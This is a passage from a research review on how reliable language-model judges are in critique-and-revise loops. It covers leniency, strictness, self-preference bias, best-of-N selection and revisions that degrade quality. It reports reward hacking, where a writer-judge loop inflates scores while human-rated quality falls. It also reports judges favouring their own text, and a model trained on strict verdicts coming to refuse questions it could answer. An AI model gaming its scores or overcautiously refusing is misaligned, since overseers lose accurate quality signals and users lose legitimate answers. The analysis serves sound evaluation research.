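The best-tested influence on what judges accept is the wording of their prompt. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had models judge 1,920 computer programs that unit tests had shown to be right or wrong. Llama and Mistral judges rejected too many programs under a strict instruction, but accepted far too many when one word was changed to make it lenient. On competition mathematics, judges overestimated the share of correct answers by 14 percentage points even with the strict wording, and by 29 with the lenient wording.

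Worked examples in the prompt can also make a judge too lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge assessed answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples showed an answer being accepted, it accepted 86.0% of answers on one dataset, 29.5 percentage points more than the human consensus. When most showed a rejection, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the consensus. Someone who builds a judge prompt from approved reports could therefore make the judge lenient by accident.

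*More Convincing, Not More Correct* also tested whether the answer being judged sways the judge, by having Qwen3 models commit to their own solution before judging the program. This improved every judge that could solve the task and made the smallest one, with 1.7 billion parameters, worse. Judges therefore seem to accept bad work partly because they rely on the author's account and partly because they lack expertise. For the sensor report, the judge could calculate the average error from the results table before reading the figure in the summary. It can't check the whole report this way, because that would mean repeating the project.

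Another popular explanation, with much weaker support, is that models are trained to please people. Developers train chat models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, and people seem to like agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred answers in three such datasets were more agreeable than the rejected ones, by 7 to 11 percentage points in two datasets and by about 2 or 3 points in the third. This shows that the training data could teach a model to agree, but not that the model will accept bad work when asked to judge it.

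There is some evidence against the idea that judges accept bad work because of a general habit of pleasing people. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites Kim and Khashabi's finding that models give in to a user more readily in conversation than when the same exchange is presented as an evaluation task, which is how a judge is normally prompted. Models also differ a lot in how freely they praise. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) looked for phrases such as "highly recommend" in reviews of ICLR papers, although the prompt had not asked for a recommendation. They appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by humans. A general habit of pleasing people would have to be much stronger in some models than in others to explain this difference. To test this cause properly, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, with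 and without the agreeable preferences, and compare them as judges.

The fourth candidate is that judges bunch their scores near the top. Several studies have observed this:

- In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), fully machine-written reviews rated nearly all of a sample of ICLR papers between 6 and 7, regardless of quality.
- *PRISM* (2026) found that human reviewers criticised papers more severely when those papers were later rejected, while AI reviewers wrote much the same kind of review for both groups.
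- In *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025), GPT-4o's lists of strengths were slightly longer for weak papers than for good ones, with an average of 7.28 items against 6.99.

Bunching is probably more a symptom than a cause, since something must make the judge score weak papers so high. It does damage when a program uses a fixed pass mark. Alharbi had a model act as editor and make the final decision on each paper from the paper and its AI reviews. The model's decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. Even the clearly rejected papers averaged about 7, so such a rule rejects very few papers.

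### Judges that are too strict

Judges can also be too strict. In *OSReward*, GPT-5.2 rejected 92.2% of the failed runs but also more than a quarter of the successful ones. On the hard set, it rejected 70% of the successful runs. A loop with such a judge would keep sending sound text back for revision, and the writer might spoil it.

Two judges with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale, all between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. On borderline answers, some judges made only wrong acceptances and others only wrong rejections. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra were among the strictest. Gemini 3.7 Flash was among the most lenient, which may partly reflect a preference for its own writing. Longer, more detailed prompts almost always made judges stricter, and the average leniency rate fell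 from 81.3% with the basic prompt to 52.4% with the longest.

A stricter judge can also reject good work. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a model answered some factual questions correctly every time it was asked, yet judges without a reference rejected between 35% and 48% of those answers. When models were trained on the judges' verdicts, a stricter standard cut one model's wrong answers from 31% to 2%, but the model also began refusing to answer questions it could have got right. Most of the correct answers that one judge rejected were also rejected by most of the others, so a veto by several judges would also lose good work.

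Worked examples seem more promising for catching bad work, at least with capable models. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) tested judges on computer-generated edits to charts. With four examples in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's rejection rate on bad work rose from 64.0% to 84.3% and GPT-5.2's from 69.6% to 82.5%. Weaker models gained a few points at most. A higher rejection rate is an improvement only if the judge still accepts good work, so anyone who tries this should measure both.

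A lenient judge may also look strict because it lists many faults. The AI reviewers in Alharbi's audit had to list each paper's weaknesses and where they occurred. They listed mostly surface-level points and gave about 7 out of 10 to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected. In a critique-and-revise loop, a judge like this could request a dozen small corrections, check that the writer has made them, and approve a report whose main conclusion does not follow from its data.

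## Do judges favour their own writing?

Many critique-and-revise loops use one model as both writer and judge. Such a judge might be lenient partly because the text is its own, which researchers call self-preference. Studies from 2026 found self-preference in many models, but earlier studies overstated it, and some judges mark their own work down.

### What counts as self-preference?

A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own text higher than a text of equal quality by another author. Suppose experts give four versions of the sensor report's methods section exactly 7 out of 10. The judge wrote one version, a related model from the same developer wrote another, an unrelated model wrote a third, and the engineer wrote the last. The judge's scores could follow any of these patterns:

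| Pattern | Judge's own | Related model's | Unrelated model's | Engineer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Preference for related models | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Preference for machine prose | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| General leniency | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A test that compares only the judge's version with the engineer's gives 8 against 7 in each of the first three rows, so it can't distinguish the three biases. The remedy depends on which bias is present, because a judge from another developer would avoid the first two but could still have the third.

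There is some evidence that language-model judges prefer machine-written prose. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which judges tended to favour AI-written clinical answers over human ones. This seemed to be due more to the answers' length and wording than to any ability to tell who had written them. AI reviewers also gave machine-written papers higher scores in the *LLM-REVal* experiments.

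Texts of unequal quality cause a different problem, because the judge's own may be better. If experts had given the judge's version 8 and the engineer's 7, a judge that gave the same scores would be right. Strong models often write the better answer, so a judge that usually picks its own may not be biased.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can distort a result. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of short answers. No judge saw its own answers, so a different model represented its family. The Qwen judge chose Qwen answers in 62% of the comparisons that included them, against an average of 46% for the other families, an apparent bias of 16 points. The Yi judge chose Yi answers about as often as the others, so it seemed to have no bias.

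But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' votes for the same answers. The Qwen judge voted for Qwen's answers 62.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the other three judges. The Yi judge voted for Yi's answers 49.7% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the other three. Both judges therefore favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 points. The average over the four families was 6.7 points.

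### How much of the early evidence holds up?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), which drew wide attention to the problem, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested models on summaries of news articles. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, which suggested that judges favour their own text because they recognise it.

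Early studies of this kind did not check whether the judge's own text was actually better, so later ones counted only cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. However, a model that can't solve a problem is probably also bad at judging answers to it, and may choose a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates self-preference from ordinary judging errors. Suppose a judge has answered a mathematics problem incorrectly. When shown its own answer beside a correct one, it votes for its own 45% of the time. The test then replaces the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer, and the judge votes for that one 40% of the time. Only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference. The other 40 points come from the judge's inability to recognise the correct answer.

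Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experimental designs, covering 37,448 comparisons, and only 10.4% of the measured bias remained. The result reversed in the 2024 news summary test. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries 47% to 50% of the vote, but gave other models' inferior summaries about 18 to 23 percentage points more.

Some biases were much larger than the average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the corrected bias of the Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 points for the 72-billion-parameter model. The largest model's result is based on only 50 wrong answers, but bias in the same family also increased with size on an instruction-following test.

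Even if authorship has no effect, a judge that votes for its own wrong answer 45% of the time will let many errors through. The correction matters for choosing a remedy, because if the judge would accept another model's mistake just as easily, changing the writer won't help, and the loop needs a judge with more knowledge of the subject.

### Does a clear rubric prevent it?

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests whether models still favour their own answers when the criteria are objective. It uses two sets of tasks whose criteria a computer program can check. In IFEval, a typical criterion is that the answer contains no commas. In LiveCodeBench, each criterion is that a piece of code passes a particular test. Twelve models produced the answers and then judged them all.

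Pombal and colleagues measure how often a judge marks a criterion as met when the answer fails it. They divide the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If a judge wrongly passes 30 of 100 failed criteria in its own answers and 20 of 100 in unrelated models' answers, the ratio is 1.5.

Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1 on IFEval, but most of these ratios were small and could be due to chance. The ratios were often higher for code, at 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5.

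GPT-5's ratio sounds worse than it is, because a ratio can be very large when both rates are low. A judge that wrongly passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' would have a ratio of 20. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its errors may also have been harder to spot than those of weaker writers. When Pombal and colleagues grouped code by how hard it was to judge and compared only within groups, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and zero in the easiest.

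They also tested more subjective criteria with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written rubrics. They had no expert verdicts for these answers, so they compared each judge with a majority vote of five large models. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave its own answers more than 4 extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave its own nearly 11. The two Llama judges did not favour their own answers.

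The bias was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about following instructions. In a rubric for the sensor report, the criterion "states the number of readings at each temperature" is therefore probably less prone to this bias than "explains the results clearly".

The judging format affected self-preference more than the choice between a rubric and a simple score did. On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when a judge compared two answers directly than when it assessed each one alone. This is a problem for critique-and-revise loops, because direct comparison is otherwise better at detecting small differences between drafts.

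### Comparing a judge with an outside panel

Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in their daily work. Each model then scored all eight answers to each question and ranked them from best to worst, without being told who had written them. The study uses three measures:

- **Answer Rank Bias** is the average rank that the other seven judges give an answer, minus the rank that its own author gives it. If the others place an answer fourth on average and its author places it second, the bias is +2.
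- **Answer Score Bias** makes the same comparison with scores from 0 to 5. If the author gives the answer 4.5 and the others give it 4.0 on average, the bias is +0.5.
- **Own-Answer Win Rate** is the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own. A judge that puts its answer third out of eight beats five of seven competitors, or 71%.

These are the results for five of the judges:

| Judge | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-Answer Win Rate |
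|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. How often a judge ranks its own answer first is a poor measure of this bias, because it also depends on the quality of the answer. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answer first, but most other judges also ranked Claude's answer first. Qwen 3.5 122B rarely ranked its own answers first because they were weak, yet it still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

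A judge can favour its own answers even when it gives them low scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. Its scores were probably low because it scores everything strictly. In a loop with a fixed pass mark, Terra might therefore judge its own drafts strictly, even though it would favour them in a direct comparison with someone else's.

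The panel is a weak standard of quality. It consists of seven models, including one related to the author model, and the planned review by doctors was incomplete. When a judge and the panel disagree, the judge may sometimes be right. The measure also can't separate a judge's preference for its own style from its preference for claims it would make itself. If a model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it may both recommend the drug and approve the recommendation.

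### Some judges mark themselves down

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer and kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a 10-point scale. Three human experts agreed with the sorting of pairs into equal and unequal in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

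Yang and colleagues showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and counted a choice only if the judge made it both times. They measured bias as the rate at which a judge chose its own answer, minus the rate at which it chose a preselected answer by another model when its own was not in the pair. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the preselected answer in 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19.3% and 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points.

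Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three showed no clear bias. But seven of the 20 had trouble recognising even a much better answer, so their results mean little. Of the other 13, six clearly favoured their own answers and four were clearly biased against them.

A model's name or reputation is not a reliable guide to its bias. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had a bias of 2.4 points, while the later DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of 22.6. A model's bias can also vary by task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own short answers here but was more lenient towards its own code in the study by Pombal and colleagues.

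### Recognition, labels and familiarity

Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges with downloadable weights which answers they had written themselves. The self-preference ratio was 1.88 for code that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it did not recognise. This fits the explanation from 2024, but it doesn't prove that recognition causes the bias, because the features that made some code recognisable could also have made it appealing to the judge.

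If judges favoured their own writing mainly because they recognised it, telling them who wrote each answer should increase the bias. When Ansari and colleagues did so for 200 questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding names therefore gives little protection against self-preference.

Telling a judge that a text is its own has a larger effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200. The models wrote no text, so the choices carried no trace of their writing style. The same models then judged the choices, scoring them from 1 to 7.

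Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own choices higher average scores, mostly because some models made better choices. The difference disappeared after Chae and colleagues controlled for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

They then told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored an average of 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. A judge's own selections averaged 4.92 with the "own" label and 4.50 with the "other" label, while other models' selections averaged 4.91 and 4.48. Most judges raised scores for work they were told was their own and lowered them for work they were told was another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5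 only lowered them.

These results don't necessarily contradict the medical study. Ansari and colleagues showed the judges real model names, and a model may not connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself, whereas the phrase "your own selection" makes the connection explicit. A loop can easily create the same effect by calling a text "your previous draft" when giving it to the judge. Omitting any mention of the author has no downside.

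Judges may also favour their own writing because it is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its own text tends to consist of tokens to which it assigns a high probability. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned roughly twice the probability per token to text from related models as to other text. Controlling for this reduced the measured preference for related models' text by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of that preference.

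Pombal and colleagues found less support for familiarity as the explanation. Among the quarter of texts most predictable to each judge, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 for code but only 1.03 for the medical conversations. Their study measured self-preference on rubrics, while the other measured preference for related models in direct comparisons, so familiarity may matter in one case and not the other.

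### Short answers and long reports

Almost all of this evidence comes from short answers, code or brief conversations. The test closest to judging a technical report is a second experiment by Chae and colleagues, in which ten models wrote 90 full-length research proposals and another model rewrote them all in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 on a 10-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Actual authorship had no significant effect, as might be expected, since the rewriting removed much of each author's style and the paired proposals already had similar scores.

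It isn't clear whether self-preference grows with length. Pombal and colleagues saw more of it in longer code and longer medical answers. Ansari and colleagues saw less of it when a model's single answer was longer than usual, but more when its conversation was. Neither study included documents of many thousands of words, so the size of the bias on a full report is unknown.

### What this means for a loop

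When one model writes and judges every draft in a loop, favouring its own writing may not change how it ranks the drafts. If it adds one point to the score of every draft, the order stays the same. The main danger is that it will pass a draft that isn't good enough. With a pass mark of 8, the loop would approve a draft that deserved 7.

But when a person wrote the original, a judge's bias toward its own writing can change which version the program keeps. Suppose the engineer's paragraph deserves 7 and the model's rewrite deserves 6.5. A judge that adds a point to its own writing gives the rewrite 7.5, and the program replaces the better paragraph with the worse one. The same could happen if another company's model wrote the first draft.

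This reasoning assumes that the bias stays constant from round to round. It may not, since *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) reported that self-refinement amplifies it.

Changing the judge's instructions can reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most criteria won overall. The bias fell by an average of 31.5%. Most of that drop came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, while the other three judges improved much less.

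Asking the judge to reason before its verdict does not reliably reduce self-preference. It sometimes increased the bias in Yang and colleagues' tests, and Roytburg and colleagues also found inconsistent effects. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on IFEval, more reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more accurate, but its self-preference ratio also seemed to rise.

### How far does a judge from another developer help?

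Using a judge from another developer removes self-preference in the strict sense, and usually the preference for related models too. Whether the final text improves depends on how good the new judge is. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer either kept it or rewrote it without being able to run the code. The table shows the share of final programs that passed all tests.

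| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review helped GPT-5.5 a great deal, but GPT-5.5's review of Claude's programs repaired 3 and broke 13. GPT-5.5 also improved its own programs by reviewing them, so self-review can help. The best results came from Claude working alone or reviewing itself, so for these tasks, using the stronger model throughout was at least as good as combining the two.

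Tests with planted errors give similar results. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, put 150 errors into 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. GPT-5.4 did not review them significantly better than the original model did in a fresh session. Nor did the original model do significantly better in a fresh session than in the conversation that produced the text.

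The two models found partly different errors. One review from each caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Song also couldn't verify some of the records for the original model.

Even very recent models can judge one another's work poorly. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed wrong and correct code written by all ten. Seven, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Replacing a model's self-review with a review by one of these models would therefore mostly change the kind of error made.

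A panel of judges from several developers can reduce the effect of any one model's bias, though Pombal and colleagues found that a panel doesn't eliminate it. A single judge's competence in the subject matters more than whether it comes from a different developer than the writing model. If two judges are equally competent, the one unrelated to the writing model is safer.

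## Does quality rise when text is revised to satisfy a judge?

Revising a text to satisfy a judge sometimes improves it. The judge's score usually goes up, but the size of the increase is a poor measure of how much the text has improved. Revision has helped most where drafts had many repairable faults and the program restricted what the writer could change, but it has sometimes made good drafts worse.

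### Choosing between versions of one text

A judge can be good at comparing systems but too inaccurate to guide the revision of a single document. If a judge scores 500 reports from each of two AI writers, its random errors largely cancel out in the averages. A loop that revises one report has to act on individual scores, which still contain those errors. Versions of one report also tend to be close in quality, so a small error can put them in the wrong order.

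Suppose the writer produces eight versions of the sensor report and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Assume that the scores and the true quality of the versions both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and measure each in standard deviations. The highest of eight random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the score rises by 1.42. If the correlation between score and quality among the versions is 0.3, quality rises by much less:

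expected rise in quality = correlation × expected rise in score = 0.3 × 1.42 ≈ 0.43

A perfect judge would have raised quality by the full 1.42 standard deviations, so this judge achieves 30% of the available improvement. In about a third of cases, the version it chooses is worse than a typical one. If a standard deviation is half a point on a ten-point scale, the score rises by 0.7 points but quality rises by only 0.2. Producing more versions widens this gap. With a hundred versions, the score rises by 2.51 standard deviations and quality by 0.75.

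This formula uses the correlation among versions of the same text, which can be much lower than the correlation across different texts. Landesberg (2026) measured both in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores across all answers, and 0.27 among answers to the same question.

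The overall figure was higher because some questions got better answers than others from every model, and the judge's scores reflected this. That doesn't help with choosing among four answers to one question. Keeping the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured only 21% of the possible gain over a random choice, and that answer was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two-thirds of the pairs it scored were tied.

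Landesberg also tested five judges on a sample of 500 questions:

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, same question | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The last column is within six percentage points of the same-question correlation for every judge, as the formula predicts. GPT-5.2 did well enough to be useful for this kind of choice. But most of these answers came from different models or from differently instructed copies of one model, while a loop usually compares drafts by the same writer. In a pilot with 24 questions and four answers from a single model, the overall correlation was 0.70, yet the judge captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot is too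 small to give a reliable figure, but it is the closest of these tests to choosing among drafts.

A judge that compares answers directly can detect some differences between answers that would get the same score. When GPT-5 compared answers in pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21% to 61%. But pairwise comparison did worse than separate scoring at choosing the best of four answers with a limited number of tokens.

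### Why a higher score proves little

The formula also implies that a loop's scores can rise even when its judge is useless. If the judge's scores have zero correlation with quality, choosing the highest-scoring of eight versions raises the score by an average of 1.42 standard deviations but leaves average quality unchanged.

*mimeo* (2026) describes a system that turns experts' public writings into instructions for AI agents. Its critique-and-revise loop raised scores by an average of 0.75 points for one type of file and 1.25 for another. However, the loop always kept the highest-scoring draft, so the final score could not be lower than the first. The model that wrote the drafts also scored them, using the checklist that guided the revisions. *mimeo* therefore warns against reading the gain as an independent measure of quality.

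In 12 runs of *HLER* (2026), an automated system for economic research, the system's reviewer gave first drafts an average score of 4.8 out of 10 and final drafts 6.3. Clarity rose by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3, which is plausible because rewriting can make a paper clearer without making its idea more original. But the same reviewer's requests had guided the revisions, so we can't tell from its scores how much of the increase a reader would notice.

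### When judge and writer share a history

In a critique-and-revise loop, the writer revises the text to address the judge's comments, which can push the text towards whatever the judge overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but real quality stays the same or falls.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with 23 personal essays from college applications. The same model, GPT-3.5 in one run and GPT-4 in another, acted as both judge and writer under separate prompts and revised each essay five times. The judge and the human raters used the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. Three people rated each version, and nobody rated more than one version from the same series of revisions, so raters couldn't reward an essay for having improved.

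With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop scored the original essays about as humans did but scored the revised ones much higher than humans did. Human scores fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which the judge's scores and the human scores both kept rising. On the others, human scores levelled off after one revision or declined in the last few rounds.

Another copy of GPT-3.5 scored the same essays one at a time, without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The judge's scores were therefore inflated because it had taken part in the loop.

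Pan and colleagues then varied how much history each role could see, giving the judge and the writer either the last round or the last three. When both saw the same rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, more so with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more than the other, the difference between judge and human scores was no longer statistically significant. The team suspects that a shared history leads two copies of the same model to misread the rubric in the same way. This doesn't fully explain why giving one of them more history should help. The result also needs repeating, because each setting had only 23 essays.

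GPT-4 showed less score inflation, and the scores humans gave its text rose in the later rounds. The experiment shows that a loop can inflate scores, but not how large the inflation would be with a model from late 2026. In any case, it takes little effort to have a fresh copy of the judge, without the history of earlier rounds, score the final text. The judge that writes the comments can still see that history.

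Judges may overrate style. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models tried to improve flawed answers with and without outside feedback. With feedback, they made relatively more changes to content, such as corrections of fact or logic, and fewer to tone or formatting. A judge that compared the answers in pairs was biased towards the stylistic changes. A judge with this bias could rate a version of a technical report with smoother sentences above one with a corrected calculation.

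### A task where the right answer is known

Human ratings of essays are subjective, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, July 2026) tested a loop on a task where a program can compute the quality of every version. The writer received a picture of a table and had to reproduce it in HTML. The program then compared the result with the correct table and scored their similarity from 0 to 1.

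The test used 476 financial tables from FinTabNet and 272 tables from OmniDocBench, which includes academic papers, textbooks and handwritten notes. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote a first version of each table and seven revisions. The same model judged each version against the picture of the table, without access to the correct table, and returned a score from 0 to 100 and a list of errors.

On FinTabNet, average quality fell from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last; 23.9% of the tables got better and 41.6% got worse. On OmniDocBench, average quality barely changed, though 20.6% of the tables got better and 25.7% got worse.

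Kim separates three possible causes: the judge may fail to choose the better version, it may give wrong feedback, or the writer may damage parts that were right.

There is strong evidence that selection failed. The table shows how average quality would change from the first version under different rules for choosing one of the eight versions.

| Version kept | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
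| First | 0 | 0 |
| Last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Highest score, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Highest score, latest if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Truly best | +0.019 | +0.026 |

The loop did produce better versions, but the judge mostly failed to choose them. On FinTabNet, keeping the first version of every table would have been better than following the judge. When two versions of a table differed, the judge again often gave them equal scores, in 49% of cases on FinTabNet and 38% on OmniDocBench, including many pairs that clearly differed in quality. The results in the table therefore depend heavily on the tie rule. Later versions tended to be worse on FinTabNet, so choosing the earliest of the tied versions helped regardless of how the judge scored them.

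Judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, tested on smaller samples of FinTabNet, also chose versions that were worse on average than the first. Pairwise comparison did no better than random choice. Kim also simulated stricter rollback rules, which accept a revision only if its score beats the current version's by a set margin. On FinTabNet, every margin tested either lowered average quality or rejected all the revisions. On OmniDocBench, a margin of 20 points captured 45% of the possible gain, but Kim chose that margin after seeing the results.

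The role of wrong feedback is less certain. In one financial table, the first version put a section label in an ordinary cell in the first column, matching the correct answer. The judge reported that this obscured the table's hierarchy, and the writer turned the label into a heading across the full width of the table. Mistaken criticisms like this one were concentrated among the tables with the largest losses, and accurate ones among the tables that improved.

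But when Kim removed the judge's comments and simply told the writer to improve the table, the writer changed fewer tables, and the average loss on 99 FinTabNet tables was almost exactly the same as with the comments.

The remaining possibility is that revision damages parts that were right. To test for this, Kim had the writer revise the same first versions without comments from the judge, once with a general instruction to improve them and once with an added instruction to keep the structure unless the picture clearly showed an error. The added instruction reduced the share of tables with severe losses from 3.6% to 0.8% on FinTabNet. On OmniDocBench, the share fell from 2.2% to 0.7%, which could be chance. The added instruction did not raise average quality, and a smaller test suggested that it might protect less well when the writer also received the judge's comments.

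Some of the measured damage may matter little to a reader. A heading across the full width of a table can be clear even if the reference answer formats it differently. But reports have their own conventions, and a judge that doesn't know them could cause similar damage. If the engineer's laboratory always gives uncertainties in a particular form, a judge might report that form as an error and the writer might change it in every table.

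The size of the average loss is also uncertain, because later runs under similar conditions did not reproduce it. In a smaller test with five other writers, the effect seemed to depend on how much room for improvement the first drafts had. The weakest first drafts gained about 0.09 on average, and the judge's choices beat random ones. A writer whose first drafts were already good lost about 0.06. This fits Zhang's formula, under which revision helps weak first drafts more than good ones.

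### Long reports lose content when agents revise them

Reports are much longer than tables, so revision can damage more. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five deep-research agents on questions with expert-written rubrics. Each agent wrote a report and then revised it in response to one of three kinds of feedback. The first was a request for a rubric item the report had missed, such as a topic or comparison. The second was a request for a format change, such as adding a summary. The third was only the instruction "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

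A language model checked which rubric items each version covered. The agents made more than 90% of the requested changes but also damaged other parts of their reports. The table shows the share of previously covered items that the revised report covered less well or not at all.

| Agent | Add a missing item | Change the format | Reflect and revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
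| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

Suppose the sensor report covers 20 rubric items and the judge correctly points out that it omits the reference thermometer. At a loss rate of 30%, the revision adds the thermometer but weakens or drops six of those 20 items. Unless the judge checks the whole rubric again, it will find that the writer followed its advice but miss the six losses.

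Overall coverage fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of agent and dataset after a request for missing content, and in all 15 after a request to change only the format. On one dataset, the sources supported 72% of the cited claims in Perplexity's first reports, but only 16% after the agent reflected and revised. Over four rounds of revision, agents also undid changes they had made in earlier rounds.

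A likely reason for these losses is that an agent rewriting a whole report can drop or alter any part of it. Wrong feedback can't explain them, because the requests were for fixes to real gaps or harmless changes of format. Neither careful prompting nor a separate revision agent solved the problem. Some of the apparent losses may be errors by the model that checked coverage, since it could change its verdict on an unchanged passage. The agents also used older models, including o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and stronger models may preserve more.

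### Papers revised on the advice of AI reviewers

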